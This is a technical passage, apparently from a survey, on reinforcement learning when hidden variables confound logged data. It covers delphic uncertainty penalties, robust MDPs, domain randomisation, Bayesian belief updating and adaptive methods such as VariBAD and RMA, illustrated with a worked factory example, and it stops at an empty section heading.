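The terms are, in order, the aleatoric, epistemic and delphic uncertainty. If the two factories are equally plausible, the aleatoric uncertainty for one part made on Fast is the average of 0.55 × 0.45 and 0.865 × 0.135, which is 0.182. The epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the log grows. The delphic uncertainty is ((0.865 − 0.55)/2)² = 0.025, and no amount of data from the same source reduces it. For Slow, the delphic uncertainty is zero because the success rate is 0.6 in both factories.

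To build a world in practice, Pace and colleagues train a network that reads a whole episode and infers a distribution over the hidden variable. Two more networks use the inferred variable to predict the old policy's actions and the value of each action. The method then reweights these values to estimate what a new policy would earn. Where the worlds give different answers, it lowers the value that the agent learns to aim for:

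Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λu(s, a), with u(s, a) = Var_w(Q_w(s, a)).

The formula resembles MOPO's penalty, but u now measures disagreement about the hidden variable. λ is also hard to choose. An agent that starts from the log's value of 0.865 for Fast would switch to Slow only if λ were above about 11. Switching is right in the first factory but wrong in the second. Pace and colleagues tried four values of λ and kept the one whose policy had the best estimated return on held-out data, but such estimates can also be biased if they leave out the hidden variable.

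### Results on sepsis and health records

The first test used a sepsis simulator in which diabetes was the hidden variable. The old policy had access to each patient's diabetes diagnosis, but the log did not include it. As expected, epistemic uncertainty fell as the log grew, and aleatoric uncertainty rose when rewards became noisier. Delphic uncertainty did not fall with more data, and it rose when the old policy relied more heavily on the diagnosis. It was highest for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the only treatment in the simulator whose effect depended on diabetes.

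The penalty also improved the policy. When the old policy was up to 46 times as likely to choose a treatment for one group as for the other, the agent with the penalty scored 54.9. Conservative Q-learning, the same learning algorithm without the penalty, scored 31.1, and imitating the old policy scored 38.5. An agent that could practise in the simulator scored 67.8, so the penalty recovered much, but not all, of the loss.

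These agents learned values directly from the log and did not plan with a model of the patients. Pace and colleagues also tried a model-based version that subtracted the penalty from the reward, as MOPO does. They report that neither this version nor ordinary model-based learning ever did better than a random policy on this problem. The penalty's success is therefore evidence that delphic uncertainty is useful, but not that penalizing it makes planning with a world model safe.

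The second test used records of more than 33,000 stays in a Swiss intensive care unit. The agents had to choose when to give fluids and vasopressors. Pace and colleagues removed variables such as age and diagnosis from the training data, then used those variables to estimate how well each policy would have done. In the table, strength is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same treatment for patients who differ only in the removed variables.

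| Removed variables | Strength | Imitation | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The penalty helped most when the removed variables had strongly influenced treatment, and made little difference when confounding was weak. The gains are smaller than in the simulator, and they are estimates, since no patient received the recommended treatments. The evaluation could correct for the variables that the researchers had removed, but not for things that doctors could see and nobody had recorded.

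Six clinicians then compared the treatments recommended for 45 artificial patient histories, without knowing which method had produced each recommendation. When much of the information was missing, they preferred the penalised policy to one that imitated the doctors in the records, but they preferred imitation when they had more information about the patient. The researchers had chosen histories in which the methods disagreed, so the results do not show how often the penalised policy would be better in ordinary practice.

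### What decides which worlds enter the ensemble?

A log is usually compatible with far more worlds than an ensemble can contain. In the factory's log, half the machines ran on Fast and 86.5% of those made good parts. If nothing is known about how the other machines would have done on Fast, its success rate across all machines could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.93. All these rates fit the log equally well, so the ensemble's disagreement depends on which ones the designer includes and how much weight each one gets. With equal numbers of worlds at 0.55 and 0.865, the variance is 0.025. It falls to 0.009 if nine worlds out of ten use 0.865, which assumes that the operator ignored wear, and to zero if all ten do.

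Pace and colleagues obtain different worlds by varying the network design, the number of dimensions of the hidden variable (from 1 to 16) and the assumed spread of its values. They use 10 worlds for the sepsis simulator and 15 for the health records, because adding more barely changed the average disagreement. This shows that they had enough worlds of the kind their procedure generates, but the procedure may still miss other kinds that matter. They leave open how best to choose the worlds.

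They argue that their method needs less expert knowledge than sensitivity analysis, which depends on an expert's choice of Γ. But choosing the worlds requires similar judgement, because assumptions about the hidden variable's spread and the form of the networks affect how much confounding the worlds contain. Those assumptions are harder for a doctor or engineer to check than a single limit on the operator's behaviour.

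The worlds won't always agree when there is no confounding, although Pace and colleagues also expect them to. The two factories produce identical logs, so any method that reads only the log must report the same disagreement for both, even though only one is confounded. Longer records can contain more evidence. Patients in the sepsis simulator who had diabetes kept it throughout, so the sequence of treatments and responses could help reveal the diagnosis. This may be why disagreement tracked the true strength of confounding so well there. The factory's log contains no such sequence because it has only one part per machine.

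## Policies chosen to hold up across hidden states

When several possible environments fit the logged data equally well, a designer can look for a policy that does acceptably in all of them instead of trying to identify the right one. The designer then needs a range of possibilities rather than an estimate of the hidden state. Someone still has to choose that range and decide whether to judge a policy by its worst result or its average.

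### The worst case and the average

Suppose the factory is about to take over a plant where between 40% and 90% of the machines are sound, and nobody can tell which. Fast's success rate would be between 0.48 and 0.83, while Slow's would be 0.6. Slow therefore has the better worst case. Mixing the two would not improve on it, because every run moved from Slow to Fast lowers the overall success rate if only 40% of the machines are sound.

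If 90% of the machines turn out to be sound, Slow produces 0.83 − 0.6 = 0.23 fewer good parts per run than Fast. The upper end of the range doesn't affect the choice, so a designer who follows the worst-case rule will pick Slow even if all the machines might be sound, and will switch to Fast only if the lower end is above 4/7.

The alternative is to maximise the average success rate under a prior, a probability distribution over the possibilities. If every share between 40% and 90% is equally likely, Fast has an expected success rate of 0.655 and is the better choice, though it gives up 0.12 in success rate if the true share is 40%. The worst-case rule suits a factory that could not survive a success rate of 0.48, but for most others it gives up a lot of expected success.

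*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses a compromise in which an adversary shifts the prior weights on a set of simulated environments towards those where the policy does badly. The new weights must stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of κ from the prior weights. Take two simulated plants with equal prior weights, one with 40% sound machines and one with 90%. With κ = 0, the rule maximises the average and picks Fast. Once κ exceeds about 0.05, the adversary can put 66% of the weight on the worse plant, and Slow becomes the better choice. The log does not determine κ, so the designer has to decide how cautious to be.

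### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP applies the worst-case rule to sequences of decisions. Let U be the uncertainty set, the transition models that the designer considers possible, and let J_T(π) again be the expected return of policy π under model T. The objective is

max_π min_{T ∈ U} J_T(π).

The policy is evaluated as if an adversary saw it and then picked the worst model in U. This approach is attractive because of a guarantee in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026). If a procedure for building U from data includes the true model 95% of the time, the chosen policy earns at least its worst-case value over U at least 95% of the time.

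For a general U the problem is very hard. Even computing the worst-case return of one given policy can be NP-hard. The usual way round this is to assume rectangularity, which means that the adversary may choose the transitions out of each state without regard to its choices elsewhere. The problem then splits into a separate one for each state, and the robust value V satisfies a Bellman equation:

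V(s) = max_{π(·|s)} min_{T ∈ U} Σ_a π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

An algorithm can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that non-rectangular uncertainty sets have no Bellman operator with this property.

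### Why rectangularity is too pessimistic

A single hidden variable usually affects many states at once, and rectangularity ignores that connection. Suppose half the factory's parts are steel and half are plastic, and the agent can see each part's material. In a warm workshop, Fast succeeds on 90% of steel parts and 50% of plastic ones. In a cold workshop, the two rates are swapped. Slow succeeds 60% of the time on both materials. Nobody records the temperature, but it is the same for every part.

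Running everything on Fast succeeds 70% of the time in either workshop. However, a rectangular set includes an impossible case in which the workshop is warm for plastic and cold for steel. Fast then has a worst case of 50% on both materials, so the robust policy runs everything on Slow, which lowers the success rate by ten percentage points.

The same thing happens over time. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, and both states lead back to the start. The agent does not know which action is which. If the actions never swap, the agent can toss a coin once, learn from the result, and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, its return is about 4.29 in the worst case. If the adversary can swap the actions at every visit, past results don't help, and the agent can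 do no better than keep tossing the coin, for a return of 2.37.

Learning can be useless even when the adversary must choose one model and keep it. If U also includes every mixture of the two cases, the adversary can choose one in which both actions lead to the reward half the time, leaving the agent nothing to learn. Grand-Clément proves more generally that when U is rectangular, closed and contains all mixtures of its members, some policy without memory achieves the best possible worst case. Under these standard assumptions, an agent that optimizes for the worst case has no reason to remember anything, which is a serious loss when the hidden state persists, as wear does.

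*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that narrower, non-rectangular uncertainty sets give less conservative policies but weaker guarantees on the loss during learning. Optimizing the average return under a prior is no easier to do exactly. Finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard even when the true model is one of just two candidates and never changes.

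### Training across simulated settings

In practice, robotics engineers mostly use an approximate version of the average-case approach, domain randomisation. The simulator draws new physical parameters ξ, such as mass and friction, from a distribution p(ξ), usually at the start of an episode, and the training algorithm looks for a policy that maximises the average return:

max_π E_{ξ ~ p(ξ)} [J_{T_ξ}(π)].

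According to the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), early work randomised mass, friction, damping and delays, and produced a policy that let a real robot push objects without further training. A later version of this method widened the ranges of the randomised values as the policy improved, and trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

*GzDRL* (2026) compared two policies for a simulated quadrotor balancing an inverted pendulum, one trained with fixed parameters and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10% either way. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters, the fixed policy averaged a reward of 440 and the randomised one 643, though scores varied widely between episodes. The randomised policy scored slightly lower during training, 398 against 428, but its task was more varied. The test varied the simulator's known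 parameters, so it doesn't show how the policies would handle effects the simulator leaves out.

Randomising over a wider range of settings does not always improve performance. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared training without randomisation to training with four increasingly wide ranges. In tests centred on the normal settings, a narrow range often improved performance, but widening it further could reduce the gain, because the policy has to cope with more kinds of environment and gets less practice in each. Kim and Sreenath object that uniform sampling gives easy and dangerous settings equal weight. They reweight the settings and add a network that makes simulated outcomes worse than the nominal model predicts. They report better results than other robust methods, including under dynamics outside the training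 distribution.

An agent with memory can do better than a single compromise policy because it can work out which setting it is in. Yu, Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning under model misspecification*, compared the two approaches on four simulated tasks. During training, an adversary varied a physical parameter between two-thirds and one and a half times its normal value. An agent that remembered the last ten steps did best at swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole and controlling a hopping robot. On a walking robot, it got worse as the torso became heavier, and an agent with the same training but no memory did best. The walking robot result shows that an agent may fail to learn how to use its memory.

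### When the real setting lies outside the range

The main objection to all these methods is that the range must include the effect the original model left out, so someone must already have thought of it. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) likewise notes that robust reinforcement learning needs an uncertainty set specified in advance, and that domain randomisation needs the real world to fall within the range of simulated ones.

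*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reports that randomising the dynamics was not enough to make a simulated walking policy work on a real four-legged robot. Engineers first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then randomised only the uncertainty that remained. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, tested a two-legged robot with a load of up to 80% of its own weight and on a floor covered in oil. They argue that under such large changes, a policy trained over a fixed range of conditions may fail or be too cautious to perform well. They instead collect data from the robot in the new conditions, update a learned dynamics model and retrain the policy inside it. They report that this was competitive with conventional methods in both conditions.

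A confidence interval computed from the logged data does not provide the missing range. With 1,000 logged Fast runs from the first plant, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.73 to 0.79. A robust policy based on this interval still chooses Fast at the second plant, where the true rate is 0.48. The 95% guarantee does not apply there because the data came from a different mix of machines.

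Making the uncertainty set larger may not change the decision. Kim and Sreenath define the set as every distribution within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of the nominal model, for each state and action. To include a success rate of 0.48 for Fast, ε must be about 0.18, nearly a hundred times the size one would choose from the 1,000 runs. But the same ε lets Slow's rate fall from 0.6 to 0.30. Fast still has the better worst case, so the agent chooses it and succeeds at a rate of 0.48, when Slow would have given 0.6. No value of ε would make Slow the better choice, because applying the same ε to both settings preserves their order. Such a set also can't include outcomes that have zero probability under the nominal model, since the divergence would be infinite.

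The designer does not have to know the cause, so the objection is weaker than it first appears. A range of 0.48 to 0.83 for Fast covers worn machines, bad lubricant and an untrained crew equally well. The designer still has to know that Fast is uncertain and Slow is not, and roughly how uncertain Fast is. The bounds for confounded logs can supply such a range, but they too depend on a judgement from outside the log.

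### Learning with sets of models

An agent can also learn during use which range to rely on. One line of theory keeps ordinary models and allows for their error. Li and Yang build a confidence set around the model that best fits the data, and make it wide enough to contain the best available approximation because the true model may not be in the class. Their bound on the total loss includes a term for misspecification. A second version of their algorithm does not need to know the size of the misspecification in advance. The agent still ends up with a single approximate model of everything.

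In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) use hypotheses that assign each action a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than a single distribution. The environment may pick a different distribution from the set each time, and its choice may depend on the agent's past actions. A hypothesis can therefore be precise about some things and vague about others. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict fairly well how objects move but can only put bounds on its predictions of what people will do.

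If M(a) is the set of distributions for action a, the value of model M is its best worst case:

f(M) = max_a min_{μ ∈ M(a)} E_μ[r].

The agent's regret after T rounds is T × f(M) minus its expected total reward. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward eventually approaches or exceeds f(M). This holds for every true model among the hypotheses, including the one with the highest f(M), and the agent doesn't need to know in advance which one that is.

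In the example where Fast wears machines out and Slow repairs them, a model with constant success rates is false, but Fast always succeeds at least 20% of the time and Slow at least 60%, whatever happened before. The hypothesis that combines these two bounds has a value of 0.6, so an agent with low regret would eventually average at least about 0.6, whereas always using Fast ends at 0.2. If an action can be a schedule for several runs, a hypothesis can also include the fact that ten runs alternating between the settings, starting with Slow, average at least 0.66 even if every machine is worn at the start. This raises the guaranteed average to about 0.66.

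Appel and Kosoy use an algorithm modelled on a betting market to learn which hypotheses hold. Each hypothesis has a bettor who gains wealth when the market's predictions fall outside that hypothesis's set and the outcomes show that the market was wrong. Another bettor profits whenever the market overestimates the reward, which limits a kind of optimism that can persist if an agent simply averages past outcomes. For problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, total regret over T episodes grows roughly as H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can match the √T rate.

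The theory still requires at least one hypothesis to be true. A vague hypothesis is more likely to be true than a precise one, but it guarantees less. "Fast succeeds between 0% and 100% of the time" is always true but gives no reason to choose Fast. If every hypothesis puts Fast's success rate at 50% or more, none is true once the machines wear out, and the guarantee no longer applies.

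## Inferring the hidden state from history

When the hidden state persists, each outcome is evidence about it, so an agent with memory can narrow down the possibilities as it acts. A robust policy instead prepares for several possible states without finding out which one it faces. Inferring the state can recover much of the performance lost by using an averaged model, as long as the agent considers the right possibilities and takes actions whose outcomes distinguish them.

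### Updating a belief

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, split such an agent into two parts. A state estimator maintains the belief b(s), and a policy chooses actions from the belief. After action a and observation ω, the new belief is

b′(s′) = Φ(ω | s′, a) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(ω | a, b).

The sum predicts how the action changes the hidden state. Φ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

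Suppose a machine's condition stays fixed for a whole episode and 80% of machines are sound. The observation is the quality of the part. If the first part on Fast is bad, the probability that the machine is sound falls to

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.24 = 1/3.

Fast's expected success rate drops from 0.76 to 0.2 + 0.7 × 1/3 = 0.43. Slow's is still 0.6, so the agent switches to Slow. After a good first part, the probability would have risen to 0.95 instead of falling to 1/3, and the agent would have stayed on Fast.

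If the condition can change, T also matters. In the version where each run on Slow repairs a worn machine with probability 0.5, one run raises the belief from 1/3 to 2/3, which makes Fast the better choice again.

The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, so the agent can plan as if the belief were the state of an ordinary MDP. The reward for action a is then Σ_s b(s)R(s, a). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra admit that this looks strange, because the agent seems to earn rewards for merely believing that it is in a good state. They argue that the expected reward is correct because the belief comes from a correct model, but this argument does not hold when the model is misspecified.

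### When a test is worth its cost

One sound machine in ten produces a bad part on its first Fast run. The agent then switches to Slow, which succeeds 60% of the time whether the machine is sound or worn, so later parts give no evidence about wear and the agent's belief stays at 1/3. An agent that always picks the setting with the higher expected success rate will never correct this false alarm, and will lose an average of 0.3 good parts on each remaining run.

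A second run on Fast would produce a good part with probability 0.43, compared with 0.6 for the alternative, so it would yield 0.17 fewer good parts on average. A good part would raise the belief to 0.69 and Fast's expected rate to 0.68. Working backwards from the end of the episode shows that this test increases the expected total number of good parts if at least four runs remain, including the test itself.

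The value of information is how much expected return improves when the agent knows more before acting. An inspection that revealed the machine's condition would let the agent average 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.7 good parts per run, so it is worth 0.1 good parts per remaining run. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this value of perfect information is an upper limit on the one-step value of trying an action.

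One-step estimates can undervalue a test. If the agent assumed that it would commit to one setting after the second Fast run, it would ignore what it could learn from later runs on Fast and think the test worthwhile only with at least six runs left. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) uses one-step estimates to choose actions and describes computing the true value of information as the most challenging next step.

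The Bayes-adaptive MDP accounts exactly for the value of information. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes it as an MDP whose state combines the visible state with a belief about the transition and reward functions, which stay constant throughout a task. Each action both earns a reward and changes the belief. The best policy, called Bayes-optimal, gathers information only when the expected gain over the remaining steps exceeds the reward lost by doing so. As *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, this policy generally earns less than one chosen with full knowledge of the environment, because gathering information can take extra actions.

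Computing a Bayes-optimal policy is intractable for all but the smallest problems. A common shortcut is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one possible environment from its belief, acts as if that environment were real, and later draws again. With a belief of 1/3, an agent that drew a new environment before every run would use Fast a third of the time. It would correct many false alarms, but it would also test on the last run, when it can no longer use what it learns.

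### Learning to infer

A neural network can learn to approximate the belief update from experience of many related tasks. VariBAD's encoder is a recurrent network that takes the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs the mean and spread of a short vector m, which represents what distinguishes the current task from the others. The policy receives the visible state together with that mean and spread, so its actions can depend on how uncertain the estimate of m is.

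Training the encoder requires no labels for the tasks. A second network, the decoder, has to predict the whole episode τ from m, including steps that the encoder has not yet read. At step t, the training objective is

E_q[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q(m | τ_{:t}) ‖ q(m | τ_{:t−1})),

where q is the encoder's distribution and τ_{:t} is the history up to step t. The first term rewards an m that predicts the episode well. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, discourages the encoder from changing its distribution more than the new evidence justifies.

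Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a small grid with a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible squares systematically, and from the second 15-step episode it matches an agent that knew the goal in advance. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode. Posterior sampling took six episodes because it kept picking one possible goal and walking straight to it, crossing squares it had already ruled out.

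Recurrent world models such as Dreamer's also compress history, but they learn to predict observations and rewards. An encoder combines each new observation with the model's memory to produce a short code. A recurrent network then uses the memory, the code and the action to compute the next memory. For simulation, another network predicts the next code from the memory alone. *Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this kind of summary is enough for optimal control if it predicts rewards and observations correctly. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a summary.

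### Rapid motor adaptation

In legged robots, the hidden state includes friction, payload and motor strength. The motors give it away, because when the controller commands a joint to move, the actual movement depends on these factors. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, use this to adapt a four-legged robot within a fraction of a second. RMA stands for rapid motor adaptation, and the method works as follows:

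1. A simulator varies 17 environmental factors, including the mass and position of a payload, the strength of each motor, friction and the height of the ground.
2. An encoder turns the 17 factors into a context vector of eight numbers. The policy reads this vector, the robot's current state and its previous action, and sets target positions for 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.
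3. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to predict the context vector from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator supplies the correct vector for each example.
4. While the adaptation module is learning, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates. If it used the correct vectors, the data would contain only good walking, and the module would not learn how to recover from its mistakes.
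5. On the real robot, both networks stay fixed. The module updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation, drawing the factors from slightly wider ranges than in training and changing them about once every 100 steps. Each success rate below is an average over three trained policies with 1,000 episodes each.

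| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Given the correct context vector | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Robust policy trained across all the settings | 62.4% |
| Estimates the 17 factors themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA without the adaptation module | 52.1% |

RMA closed about four-fifths of the gap between the robust policy and one given the correct context vector. Estimating the factors themselves worked worse, perhaps because some have indistinguishable effects on the robot's movement. The vector only needs to encode how the robot should walk, so it can omit differences between those factors.

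The real robot crossed a patch of oily plastic in 90% of its attempts. In the attempt that Kumar and colleagues plotted, two of the estimated numbers changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while the floor was slippery. The robot also got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of trials, though its training had not included stairs. The indoor comparisons with other controllers used only about five trials per condition.

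RMA's policy trains with the correct context vector, so it never has a reason to take an action just to gain information. This limitation does not show in walking, because a robot gets new evidence with every step whatever it does. An agent trained this way in the factory would learn to use Slow on worn machines and Fast on sound ones, but not to retest a machine after a false alarm. VariBAD's policy trains with its own uncertain estimates, so it can learn that a test is worthwhile.

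### Using the hidden state in training

Like RMA, many methods use privileged information, which is available during training but not deployment. Lambrechts and colleagues studied how to add it to Dreamer. An earlier version, Informed Dreamer, learned to predict the true state instead of the next observation, but its encoder still read only observations. If an observation contains no information about part of the state, the model can at best predict that part's average, much as an averaged model does with wear.

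Reinformed Dreamer adds a second encoder that reads the true state during training. The network that predicts the next code learns to match this encoder, and the ordinary encoder learns to match the predictions. After training, the agent acts on observations alone, without the second encoder. Lambrechts and colleagues tested it on 32 simulated tasks, including navigation by a noisy altitude reading and robot control with joint positions hidden. With five training runs per task, it matched or beat both earlier versions of Dreamer on all but four tasks. Training took about 20% longer. Scaffolder, a rival method with two world models, performed similarly on most tasks but took roughly 80–120% longer to train than the original Dreamer.

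In the hardest version of Haklidir's driving task, a learner without guidance from the teacher, which could see the full state, had an average return of 75. A learner with constant guidance averaged 106, and one whose guidance gradually faded averaged 117. The unguided learner also had no memory, so the comparison exaggerates the teacher's contribution. The hidden vehicles were resampled at each step, which made the task a weak test of inferring hidden state that persists.

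### How limited data hides a visible state

An agent can see the full state and still not know what it implies. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in zoos that each provide a map showing their enclosure. The robot can follow the map or look through the windows. Looking through the windows works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on maps. But if it would misread more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is the better policy for new zoos, even though a perfect map reader would do better in every zoo.

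Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. Let D be the training data and P(M | D) the probability of each environment M given those data. At the start of an episode, chance selects an environment from this distribution without telling the agent which one. The objective is

J(π) = E_{M ~ P(M | D)}[J_M(π)],

where J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in environment M. The environment's identity is the hidden state, so the best policy generally adapts to what happens during the episode. This objective equals the expected return in the real environment only if the prior distribution over environments is correct.

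One test of this idea used a guessing game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and loses 1 point for each wrong label until it guesses correctly. A standard deep Q-learning agent did well on training pictures, but when it mislabelled a new one, it repeated the same wrong answer. The best strategy is to try the most likely label first, then the next most likely, and so on.

Suppose an agent must guess what a picture shows until it is right, and it assigns an 80% probability to a coat and 20% to a shirt. If it remembers its guesses, it can try "coat" first and then "shirt", which takes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. Without memory, it should guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. It then says "coat" two-thirds of the time and averages 0.8 wrong guesses. If it always says "coat", it never finishes in the 20% of cases where the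 picture shows a shirt.

Their practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on different resamples of the training levels. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. In 2021 they compared LEEP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on four games from the Procgen benchmark, using 200 training levels and five runs per game. LEEP scored higher on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. On BigFish it matched PPO, and its scores varied less between runs. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's score on new levels fell below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP's did not.

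An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO on Maze, but by less, so part of LEEP's advantage comes from making the policies agree. Ghosh and colleagues describe four resamples as a crude approximation. LEEP's policies also have no memory, so they can hedge by acting randomly but cannot rule out a guess after it fails.

### Estimating one property and freezing the rest

Kajitsuka, Murooka and Kanehiro (2026), in *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration*, tested a more direct kind of adaptation, in which the robot estimates a hidden property of the object it is handling. The objects looked identical but had different centres of mass. The robots learned by imitating a human operator, who put an object down and grasped it elsewhere if it tilted.

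A dynamics model learned to predict what the robot would sense next. It also learned one number, d, for each type of object in the demonstrations. The policy then learned to choose actions from its observations and d. During use, both networks stay fixed. The robot starts with a plausible value of d, such as the one for an object with its weight in the middle, and compares the model's recent predictions with what happened. It then changes d slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error:

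d ← d − η × (slope of the prediction error with respect to d),

where η sets the size of the change.

On a real robot that had to place a soft pouch in a frame, this raised the success rate from 40.7% to 66.7%. With only 27 trials of each method, chance may account for part of the gain. When the robot had to push a box without turning it, 50% of trials succeeded with the estimate and 48% without it. The dynamics model limited performance on this task. After the researchers retrained it on the robot's own attempts, successful or not, the success rate rose to 65% with the same policy.

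In a simulated task, the robot had to lift a bar and keep it level. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Centres of mass seen in training | New centres of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last 0.2 seconds | 85.6% | 21.7% |
| Reads the last 1.5 seconds | 85.6% | 6.7% |
| Reads the last 0.2 seconds and d, estimated from images | 92.2% | 32.5% |
| Reads the last 0.2 seconds and d, estimated from exact positions | 96.7% | 30.0% |

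The estimate d helped on familiar objects but worked much less well on new ones. It could also cause errors. In some pouch trials, d changed too slowly after the pouch tilted, and the robot tried to push the tilted pouch into the frame. The policy without d never did this. A wrong estimate of the hidden state can therefore lead an agent to ignore information in its current observations.

### Conditions missing from the belief

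Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the conditions that the agent considers. Suppose a machine has a faulty feeder, which reduces its success rate to 50% on Fast and 30% on Slow, but the agent considers only "sound" and "worn". Each good part on Fast multiplies the odds that the machine is sound by 4.5, and each bad part divides them by 8. As good and bad parts accumulate in equal numbers, the agent becomes nearly certain that the machine is worn and settles on Slow, which has the lower success rate.

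The machine then makes bad parts 70% of the time, but both candidate conditions predict 40%. Even a hundred bad parts in a row would leave the belief unchanged, because they would not favour one condition over the other. A monitor that compared predictions with outcomes would detect the problem.

Learned encoders have a similar weakness, because they can only learn to encode factors that varied in training. If every simulated floor had the same friction, RMA would not learn to represent friction in its context vector. This is probably also why the predictors Khan and Šiljak studied did not use the motion of the block on a slippery floor.

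Training doesn't have to include every situation the agent will meet. RMA often worked on stairs, which were not in its training, perhaps because they disturb the robot's movement in ways that resemble the uneven ground it trained on. But success with the bar fell to about 30% at new centres of mass, even though only the position of a weight along one line had changed.

### How much history is enough?

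A policy that reads only a fixed window of recent history loses any evidence older than that window. For example, a robot may detect an off-centre weight while lifting an object, but if its policy reads only the last 0.2 seconds, it no longer has that information when it grasps the object again.

Suppose the factory's agent remembers only the last three runs. After a bad part on Fast, it uses Slow three times, and by then its memory contains no evidence about wear. Its belief returns to 0.8 and it tries Fast again. This corrects false alarms by accident, but it also makes a worn machine run on Fast at least once in every four runs, which lowers average output by at least 0.1 good parts per run.

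A longer window can reduce performance. Using 1.5 seconds of history reduced success on unfamiliar bars from 21.7% to 6.7%. Kajitsuka and colleagues cite earlier work which found that policies with long histories can learn coincidental patterns in the demonstrations that mislead the robot once its own behaviour differs. In Haklidir's driving task, the return rose from 109 with one observation to 127 with three, then fell to 122 with five. Those figures come from single training runs, so the small drop may be noise.

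Geiger, Eloy and Wyart (2021), in *How Memory Architecture Affects Learning in a Simple POMDP*, show that very little memory can be enough in principle. Their agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine without knowing which is better. One of their policies stays with an arm, gains confidence after a win, loses confidence after a loss, and switches only when its confidence is at the bottom. With M levels of confidence, the long-run chance of playing the worse arm is

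α^(2M−1) / (1 + α^(2M−1)), where α = (1 − μ)/(1 + μ)

and μ is the difference between the arms' success rates, which average 50%. If the rates are 60% and 40%, four levels are enough to bring this chance down to 5.5%.

An agent that remembers only its last few choices and results can also do very well, because it can record its earlier conclusions in the pattern of arms it plays. Finding such policies is much harder. When Geiger and colleagues trained agents from random starting points, agents that could use their memory in any way performed very poorly. Agents with a fixed record of recent events did significantly better, because they had fewer ways to fail.

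### Too many or too few hidden states

The designer of a POMDP model usually has to decide how many hidden states it contains, and too many can be as harmful as too few. Zhang and Jiang attribute one failure to having too many states, in the example where two models fit the same log but disagree about a policy that always goes right. Only the last action matters in the real environment, so it needs no memory of earlier ones, but both models keep a separate hidden state for every sequence of past actions. With 20 actions, that makes more than half a million states by the last decision. One of the models predicts the same observations as the real environment under every policy, but identifying which one would take an enormous log.

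Zhang and Jiang prove a guarantee that allows the assumed number of hidden states to be too high or too low. It requires that later observations carry enough information to tell the hidden states of every candidate model apart. The real environment's own hidden states don't have to meet this condition. The policy that produced the log must also have chosen its actions from the current observation alone. The error in a new policy's predicted return is then at most proportional to

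√(log(|𝓜|/δ)/n + ε),

where |𝓜| is the number of candidate models, n the number of logged episodes and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The multiplier grows with the length of the episode, with how hard the hidden states are to tell apart, and with how far the new policy departs from the old one.

The term ε is the average log-likelihood per episode under the true model minus that under the best candidate. More episodes shrink the first term but not ε. If each episode consists of two parts made on Fast by the same machine, and the model allows for only one condition, ε approaches 0.083 as the log grows. A model with two conditions can reduce ε to zero.

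## Revising the model during use

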